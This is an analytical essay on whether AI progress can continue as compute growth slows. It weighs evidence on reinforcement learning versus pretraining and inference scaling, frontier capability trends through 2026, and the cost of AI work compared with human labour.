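The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs ended before they levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for a ceiling to be estimated. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained about 90% of the variation. These models were the same size and had the same kind of RL, so the differences in their ceilings came from how much pretraining they had received.

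Shen and colleagues then studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model gains too little from RL. As the budget grows, further pretraining helps less and RL should get a larger share. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the researchers also used their formula to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Shares close to the best one performed almost as well, but the upward trend was robust.

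Raising the RL share of a fixed budget from 5% to 32% gives a one-time 6.4-fold increase in RL compute. At Nesov's post-slowdown rate, a further tenfold increase takes almost seven years, versus less than two years at the present rate. If pretraining also stops improving, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model by no more than the previous one did, and eventually by less as the model nears its performance ceiling.

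To check whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They saved 14 versions along the way and gave each the same further training, ending with RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again reached higher success rates after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to chess. But because the researchers used only one model size, they could not test how the best division of compute changes as models grow.

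Predictions for larger models are also less accurate. When the researchers left out one model size and predicted its results from the others, the typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. Applying the formula to a frontier model requires the same kind of upward extrapolation across a far larger gap in model size.

### RL without a pretrained model

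In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 study from Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without pretraining to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared the agents with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. One agent beat another if it scored higher in the same version of the game.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised the best agent's Elo rating by a roughly constant amount, 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they can keep rising, whereas a success rate must flatten as it nears 100%. The average game score was much harder to predict. Whether RL seems to level off can therefore depend partly on the measure used.

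If compute grew more slowly, yearly gains would shrink even if each tenfold increase in compute still added the same number of points. In Starpilot, multiplying compute by 3.55 each year would add about 133 points a year, enough for each year's agent to beat the previous year's in 68% of comparisons. If compute were multiplied by only 1.4 each year, the gain would be 35 points and the win rate 55%.

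The largest runs used 100 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and in both games they fell about 80 points short of the prediction. The shortfall could be the start of a levelling-off, or the researchers' settings may have been less suitable at that scale. In Craftax, the agent still achieved 54.0% of the maximum score, well above the previous best of 20.6%.

Progress in Craftax was also uneven. Agents first learned to fight enemies, then partly stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which brought larger rewards. During this shift, a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law can cover all kinds of RL, because results depend on how the rewards and the task interact. Their doubt is a reason for caution in applying the ScaleRL or chess curves to other work.

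### Whether RL adds abilities

RL can produce lasting progress only if it keeps building new abilities instead of drawing out those a model acquired in pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that RL mainly makes a model favour lines of reasoning that it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RL did better than the original models when given one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up or did better.

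With enough attempts, the original model can solve more problems than the model trained with RL. Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and that RL raises the chance to 95% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 10% to 47.5%. With 50 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 99.5% to 50%, because the RL-trained model never solves the second problem. A customer who needs an answer on the first attempt would still much prefer the RL-trained model.

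Other studies found signs of new abilities after RL. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) reported that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL for 16,000 GPU-hours had solution strategies that the original model lacked. Short RL runs may therefore understate what RL can add.

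Shen and colleagues examined the dispute more directly in chess, where they could estimate the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened the model's preference for a wrong move. Exaggerating the model's earlier preferences explained only part of the change.

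These results put RL somewhere between the two positions. A move with a probability of just under 5% is unlikely in one attempt but has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16. RL improves the model by making such a move more likely, but the earlier model might also have found it given many attempts. Many of the moves may have started with probabilities far below 5%. In the larger chess models, success within 16 attempts hardly rose during RL and sometimes fell slightly, while additional pretraining raised it. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding, even though RL did surface some unlikely moves.

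RL can create new abilities in some settings. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a very high level from self-play alone. The Craftax agents also had no earlier abilities for RL to draw out. Language models are harder to train from scratch with RL because they can write so many different outputs that an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. Even after pretraining, a model trained with ScaleRL learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail.

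A model could still build up new abilities in steps. RL on easier problems might make it just good enough to solve harder ones occasionally, and those successes would provide the next rewards. Lasting growth would require a long series of such steps, with new problems at every level of difficulty. The experiments on fixed sets of problems don't test whether a model can progress this way.

### Exchanging training for inference

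Using more inference compute is another way to improve the performance of a fixed pretrained model. How well it can substitute for training compute depends on how much extra inference compute gives the same gain as a given increase in training compute.

Two studies from before the first reasoning models roughly estimated how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents to play the board game Hex and let some of them search through more possible moves before playing. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques, including search and repeated attempts. As a rule of thumb from this work, using about 1,000 times the inference compute brought the same improvement as using 100 times the training compute. Inference compute was somewhat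 more effective in Jones's Hex experiments, where about 15 times as much matched ten times the training compute.

At the rule-of-thumb rate, more inference could compensate for slower growth in training compute for a while. If training compute grows 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55 times, inference per task would have to grow about fourfold each year to make up the difference. A 1,000-fold increase would be enough for about five years. After ten years, each task would need more than a million times as much inference as at the start. Villalobos and Atkinson also found that each technique works only over a limited range, so inference scaling is more likely to delay a slowdown than to replace growth in training compute indefinitely.

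The exchange rate may have changed since the early estimates, which did not cover language models that had learned through RL to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. A model that makes better use of long outputs should need less extra inference for the same gain. Ord later used OpenAI's published curves for o1 to make separate estimates for RL and inference.

A developer who knows how much compute it will have for inference may also want to pretrain differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated the best model size and amount of training text when a model can make several attempts at each question. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, as in Nesov's calculation, and each attempt takes about two per parameter per output token. A smaller model can therefore train on more text with the same training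 compute and make more attempts with the same inference compute.

The usual rule for pretraining, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. It ignores the cost of inference. When Roberts and colleagues included that cost, the best models were much smaller and trained for far longer. They tested this on more than 100 models with fewer than 1 billion parameters each. In one test, the models had to complete the last word of a passage:

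| | Conventional choice | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Pretraining tokens | about 9 billion | about 115 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 21 | about 3,100 |
| Attempts per question | about 2 | 27 |
| Questions with at least one correct attempt | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The smaller models did better than the conventional choice on all eight tasks. On one set of science questions, though, even the best model succeeded only 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the conventional choice. Small models kept their advantage after further training on example answers, but the best models were then somewhat less extreme. The researchers did not test RL.

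The shortage of text makes this advice hard for frontier developers to follow. For the same training compute, a model one twelfth of the size needs twelve times as much text. Developers could follow the advice for smaller models, but at the frontier they would reach the text limit sooner. Choosing a better model size also gives a one-off gain, so further growth would still need larger training or inference budgets.

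### Repeated attempts and checkers

If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, even 1,000 attempts give less than a 10% chance, and if it is zero, no number of attempts will help. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful for problems that the model can solve occasionally.

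Using the average success rate on a test can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another never, for an average of 25%. Putting 25% into the formula gives a 94% success rate after ten attempts. The true average is 50%, because the model almost always solves the first problem within ten attempts and still never solves the second. Roberts and colleagues corrected for this by modelling how difficulty varies across problems.

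A question also counted as solved if any attempt was right. In practice, someone has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy when a program can test the answer reliably, as with a formal proof or code that has thorough tests, but much harder for a business plan or a scientific interpretation.

Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. Suppose that it accepts every right answer but also accepts a share q of wrong ones, and that the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is:

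p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Chance that one attempt is right | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. As problems get harder and p falls, the checker has to improve roughly in proportion. Otherwise, a company could spend more and more on inference without getting more reliable work.

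Taking the most common answer requires no separate checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. When a model strongly favors a wrong answer, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote. The chess experiments showed that RL can create such preferences on hard puzzles.

Unreliable checkers limit RL too. If a checker accepts wrong answers during training, it rewards the model for producing them. Better checkers could therefore raise the performance that both RL and repeated attempts can reach with more compute, but performance would keep rising only if checkers kept improving as tasks became harder.

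### From small models to the frontier

The experiments that varied pretraining were tiny by frontier standards. The chess models used at most about 10²⁰ operations for RL, and Roberts and colleagues used less than that for pretraining. Nesov estimates that a 2026 frontier model takes about 40 million times as many operations as the largest chess runs. A trend that holds over a few orders of magnitude could easily change over the next seven. Shen and colleagues warn that the best RL share may follow a different pattern in larger models, and they don't offer their numbers as predictions for language models.

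The choice of tasks may matter even more. Chess puzzles and mathematics problems have definite answers, and a model can attempt them thousands of times using little compute. Much of the work included in the definition of AGI takes longer and is harder to judge. A model that needs days for one attempt receives rewards slowly, and a single success or failure at the end shows little about which decisions were good. Even in chess, the models learned to consider more moves but hardly to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

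Abilities gained through RL also did not transfer far in these experiments. Tan and colleagues' models became better at unfamiliar mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. They improved only slightly on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If the same were true of frontier models, developers would have to build suitable tasks and checkers for each kind of work. But these models practised only mathematics, and training on many subjects at once might teach more general methods.

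Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for a similar pattern in thousands of openly available models. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would exceed after all later training. This score stayed fairly stable from one period to the next on four of six tests. It kept rising on hard mathematics problems, so developers were getting more mathematical ability out of the same pretraining compute.

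The gap between models before and after this later training also varied by task. After pretraining alone, models were already close to the best achievable score on a test that relies mostly on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment, and developers changed their data and methods as well as their use of RL. Still, their results fit the pattern in the experiments, where later training helps most on tasks that let a model practise and check its work, and much less on tasks that require more knowledge.

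Most of these experiments used the same problems throughout, whereas frontier developers can keep adding new kinds of tasks. The ceilings therefore don't show how far RL could go with a growing supply of tasks. They do make it unlikely that a developer could keep up the present pace of progress just by running more RL on the same pretrained model and problems.

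## The record of frontier models: where the gains came from

SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that for about a year and a half OpenAI built its leading models, from o1 through o3 to the GPT-5 series, on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The gains therefore came from RL, other training after pretraining, and longer reasoning. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, shows how large they were.

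| Model | Release | ECI | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | starting point |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | RL and long reasoning |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | about ten times as much RL as o1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | probably more RL again |

OpenAI also tried a larger pretraining run with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, which was 11 points above the original GPT-4 of 2023, partly because of two years of better algorithms, but 5 points below o1. Ord thinks RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so RL looked like an inexpensive way to improve them.

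### Splitting RL from longer reasoning

Reasoning models also write far more before they answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared two Anthropic models to separate this effect from that of RL training itself. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and the other was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base. The reasoning model's score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used, and Ord used this trend to estimate its score if it wrote no more than the base model did. Any advantage at equal length is RL's direct contribution, and the rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

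| Test | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much as the base model. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed about half of the gains to RL and half to inference scaling. To measure the effect of RL alone, they used the reasoning model with its thinking mode off, but it still wrote about twice as much as the base model in that mode.

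Ord's split covers only one pair of models, and it understates RL's contribution in one respect. The base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so most of the points in the third column depended on both RL and inference.

### The slope of RL scaling

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes covering a hundredfold increase. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of the two charts.

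A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times as much RL. A later chart that included o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over four factors of ten, which implies that the same gain would take about 7,400 times as much RL. Ord rounds this to 10,000.

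Ord's rule of thumb is that RL must be scaled up by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. Ten times as much RL should then be worth about three times as much inference, and o3 did match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 in programming and science, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL it used for GPT-5, so that comparison can't confirm the rule. The inference slope has better support than the RL slope, which comes from one developer and one competition. Ord also found the inference slope in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on a different kind of test.

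Ord then applied the older estimate that 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a million, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between successive early GPT models.

RL was still worth scaling because it started with so little compute. If pretraining compute is 1 and RL compute is R, the total is 1 + R, so a tenfold increase in R hardly changes the total until R approaches 1. The last column below shows how long each increase would take if pretraining stayed fixed, RL received all the growth in training compute, and the total grew 1.4x a year, Nesov's post-slowdown rate.

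| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in total | Years at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.1× | 0.3 |
| 10% → 100% | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8× | 1.8 |
| 100% → 1,000% | 2 → 11 | 5.5× | 5.1 |
| 1,000% → 10,000% | 11 → 101 | 9.2× | 6.6 |

By Ord's rule, every row brings the same improvement. In November 2025 he estimated that developers had already increased the compute used for RL about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. For xAI's Grok 4, trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean using about 200 billion chips. Ord expected another jump or two from increasing RL 10 or 100 times, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

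### How much a model learns from a reward

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests why RL might scale so poorly. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, which leaves about 3 bits per token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries on average this many bits:

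H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Early reasoning models used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on hard mathematics problems, so each token yielded less than 0.0001 bits, about a 30,000th of the yield per token in pretraining. Ord guesses that software tasks at the limit of o3's ability took about a million tokens, which lowers the yield another hundredfold. The yield per token falls further as developers train models on longer tasks.

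These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the information in web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Developers can also give richer feedback. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI coding company Cursor, describes one method. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long attempt, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the developers insert a short hint at that point and record how it changes the model's token probabilities. They then train the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This gets around the one-bit limit by giving the model a signal about the particular step that went wrong, instead of one reward for hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor does not report how much the method contributed.

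Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but learning one game helped them little with others. Pretraining on the web, by contrast, gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that their developers had not expected. If Ord is right, RL will keep raising scores on the tasks developers train for, while other abilities lag behind. This lag would matter a great deal for AGI, which needs nearly all of those abilities.

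### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in February 2026 that the RL data were too sparse to support strong conclusions. Ord had measured slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. But his paper reproduces a later version of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, which confirms the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts are still secret, and a few points from one company are weak evidence for a general law.

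The figure of 10,000 is also very sensitive to the slope. Going from 20% to 80% takes 10^(60 ÷ s) times as much RL compute, where s is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase. That is 10,000 times as much if s is 15, 1,000 if s is 20, and 100 if s is 30, which is the same as for inference. Epoch AI points out that better methods can change the slope this much. ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method, although at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget. Developers have since built better and more varied tasks, and much of their effort has gone into subjects that a mathematics competition doesn't measure.

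Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. It adds that RL lets a model complete tasks that the earlier model could not have completed with any amount of inference. Comparing the two methods on a test where both work misses this benefit.

Ord's calculation still holds after the reply because it doesn't depend on the slope. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, whether it brings 15 points or 30. A better slope makes each increase more valuable, but only continuing improvements in method would offset slower compute growth year after year. The estimate of 10,000 is much weaker, and so is the millionfold figure derived from it.

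### RL's share of training compute

Josh You of Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 without estimating a slope. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Josh You argued that if this pace continued, RL compute would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

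He had to infer the starting point from the few developers who disclosed details.

| Model | RL compute (operations) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

The last two models were first trained on examples written by stronger reasoning models, so they probably needed less RL than a model at the frontier. Estimates differ even for DeepSeek. Khatri and colleagues gave 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. If o1 used about as much RL as DeepSeek-R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months and 10²⁷ in about nine, so You's date did not depend much on the exact size of the largest runs.

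Two months later, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the first sign that the two were converging. On the ECI, Grok 4 scored 146.9, almost 8 points above Grok 3 but only level with o3, which probably used much less RL. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity between RL and pretraining compute but were probably close.

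The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor. Digital Applied, a technology blog, reports that the company increased RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute for this later training than had gone into pretraining the base model. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, went into Cursor's own training. That is almost six times the compute used for the base model, though it includes some further pretraining on code. Cursor is a special case because it started from an open model that another company, Moonshot, had already pretrained.

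OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how they split training compute between pretraining and RL for their leading models. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that a major supplier of training data now works mostly on RL, but demand for data is a poor guide to compute. The split also depends on whether it is measured in operations or money. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed during RL and at 15–35% during pretraining. At the midpoints, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so a developer that divides its operations equally spends two thirds of the money on RL.

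You's forecast was therefore right for xAI and Cursor, and plausible but unconfirmed for the three leading developers. Those three might also choose to stop well short of using nearly all their training compute for RL. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of a fixed compute budget to give to RL rose as the budget grew, but reached only about a third. Cursor itself is now pretraining a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

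### Capability trends to late 2026

The ECI shows no slowdown in progress up to June 2026. Progress should have slowed if RL had run out of room to grow during 2025 or early 2026 and nothing had replaced it. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The older, non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year.

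None of the models released in the following two months beat Fable 5's score of 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6, while the trend line had risen to 165.3 by early September. A pause of this length is not unusual. After GPT-5, the record rose by only 0.3 points in more than three months before Gemini 3 Pro added almost 3. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164.5 to 174 for the next record-setting model. A new record below that range would be better evidence of a slowdown than the summer's pause. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence against a slowdown, at least for one company up to October.

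The shape of the trend gives a clue about whether the gains will last. Epoch AI examined four capability measures and found that three had accelerated. The best description of those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a faster trend. On the ECI, the jump was about 5 points. By June 2026 the reasoning trend was about 18 points above the old trend's projection, so nearly three quarters of the difference had built up after the jump. This rules out a single gain at the start, but developers could still have been using up a limited reserve over two years, because a series of tenfold increases in RL, each costing almost nothing, would also produce a straight line.

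The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted with RL. This difference fits Ord's guess about breadth, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily go undetected.

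The timing of the gains cannot isolate RL's contribution either, because developers increased RL, gave models more inference compute and taught them to write out their reasoning within the same few months. Something besides reasoning models may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1 was announced, though it dates a similar acceleration in time horizons to October.

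METR's time horizons have become a poor test of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027. Wiblin noted that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's range, often completing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. A slower doubling time at this level could be due to the test as easily as to the models.

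Mathematics has no such upper limit. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was a general language model and used no mathematical software. It tried possible approaches one by one, including a laborious one that a human mathematician had started and given up. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems. These results make it hard to argue that capability levelled off in 2026 in subjects where answers can be checked, and longer reasoning should make this kind of long search possible. But they don't show how progress depends on compute. OpenAI did not disclose how much inference it had used on this problem, or on others where the model failed.

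### The jump with Claude Mythos

Pretraining seemed to matter again in April 2026, when Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* examined Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Growth in ECI scores rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart. Opus 4.7, released within days of Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

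Wiblin credits a larger pretraining run, citing rumours that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models. An outside estimate of its training compute is about 10²⁷ operations, which is close to the industry's long-run trend, so Anthropic may have been catching up after a period of smaller runs. The public ECI supports this reading. Fable 5, a publicly released successor to Mythos Preview, scored only half a point above the trend for all developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had come within a point of Fable 5's score in April.

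Anthropic attributed the gains to human research that it would not describe. Some of the detailed results look like the effect of a larger pretrained model. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* points out that Mythos did much better on tests of memorised facts and made up fewer answers. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the hacking gains may instead have come from training the model directly on cyberattacks with RL, since a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Both explanations could be right, each for a different part of the improvement.

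Even full disclosure might not settle how much each input contributed. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL, as it did in the chess experiments. Suppose a better pretrained model alone would add 2 points, more RL alone would add 3, and the two together add 8. The extra 3 points come from combining the two, so they can't be credited to either input alone.

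If pretraining did cause most of the jump, slower growth in compute would make such jumps rarer. Wiblin expects one every year or two as developers get more chips. At Nesov's rates, a fivefold increase in pretraining compute takes about 15 months now but would take almost five years after the slowdown. Gains from RL would slow as well, because developers would wait longer for better pretrained models to apply it to.

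## What AI labour costs per task

For most work, customers will pay for longer reasoning only up to roughly what a person would charge. Inference per task could therefore keep growing for a while after pretraining budgets level off if frontier models cost far less than people, but it has little room to grow if they already cost about as much. The best estimate is that models cost about 3% as much as a person on software tasks they can already do.

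### Ord's hourly costs

METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, but not the cost of completing them. METR's total spending doesn't show this cost either, because METR runs each model until more computation stops helping, and often well beyond that point. Ord tried to estimate the cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025.

He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would need for that task. If a model has a two-hour horizon and completing a task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. If time horizons and costs per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, each model that sets a new record is less competitive with human labour than the last.

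Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plots time horizon against the budget per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight diagonal line. Human engineers follow such a line because they cost about $120 an hour on both short and long tasks. The models' curves eventually flatten. Ord marked each model's "sweet spot", where its hourly cost is lowest, and its "saturation point", where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

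| | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost at longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, part of METR's trend would come from inference spending that cannot keep growing, and practical uses of AI would fall further behind the trend. He also cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

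Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the rising cost of AI per task. A model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second kind of increase has to stop, because it brings the cost of AI closer to that of a person. In the discussion of that essay, Ryan Greenblatt added that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early. An agent set up to work within a small budget might do better, so the curves may overstate the cost of a given time horizon.

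### Woodruff's cost ratios

Anders Cairns Woodruff reanalysed METR's public data in 2026 to find out which kind of cost increase had occurred. His cost ratio is the average inference cost of a model's successful runs on a task, divided by what a person would cost for the same task. For each model, he took the median ratio across the solved tasks that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. Most of the data included only a total token count, so he estimated costs using the average of each model's input and output prices.

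For current frontier models, the median ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3%. At that ratio, a two-hour task would cost $240 for a person paid $120 an hour and about $7 for a model. The ratio did not trend upward as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The model cost per task rose because the tasks were longer.

Woodruff then asked how fast time horizons would have grown if customers had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost:

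chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

The first factor falls as tasks get longer. The second rises, because the long tasks that models can solve tend to be cheap compared with human labour. The affordable time horizon is the longest task for which the product of the two is at least 50%. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. If progress had depended on paying an ever larger share of the human cost, the tightest cap should have slowed it much more.

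According to Woodruff, Ord's cost estimates are too high because he divided the budget for the longest tasks by a shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. A model's time horizon is an estimate fitted to tasks of many lengths, and successes on tasks much longer than the horizon help to raise it, so the budget has to be large enough to pay for those successes. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

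Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as Woodruff's medians, and the difference in length accounts for only a factor of 2.5. Most of the rest probably arises because Ord's figure is a maximum budget, which must also cover unusually expensive successes, while Woodruff's is a median. A customer who sets a $10 limit does not spend $10 on every task, so Woodruff's figure is closer to the typical bill for a success. His analysis also covers more and newer models, so it is the better guide to the trend.

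### Costs that the 3% leaves out

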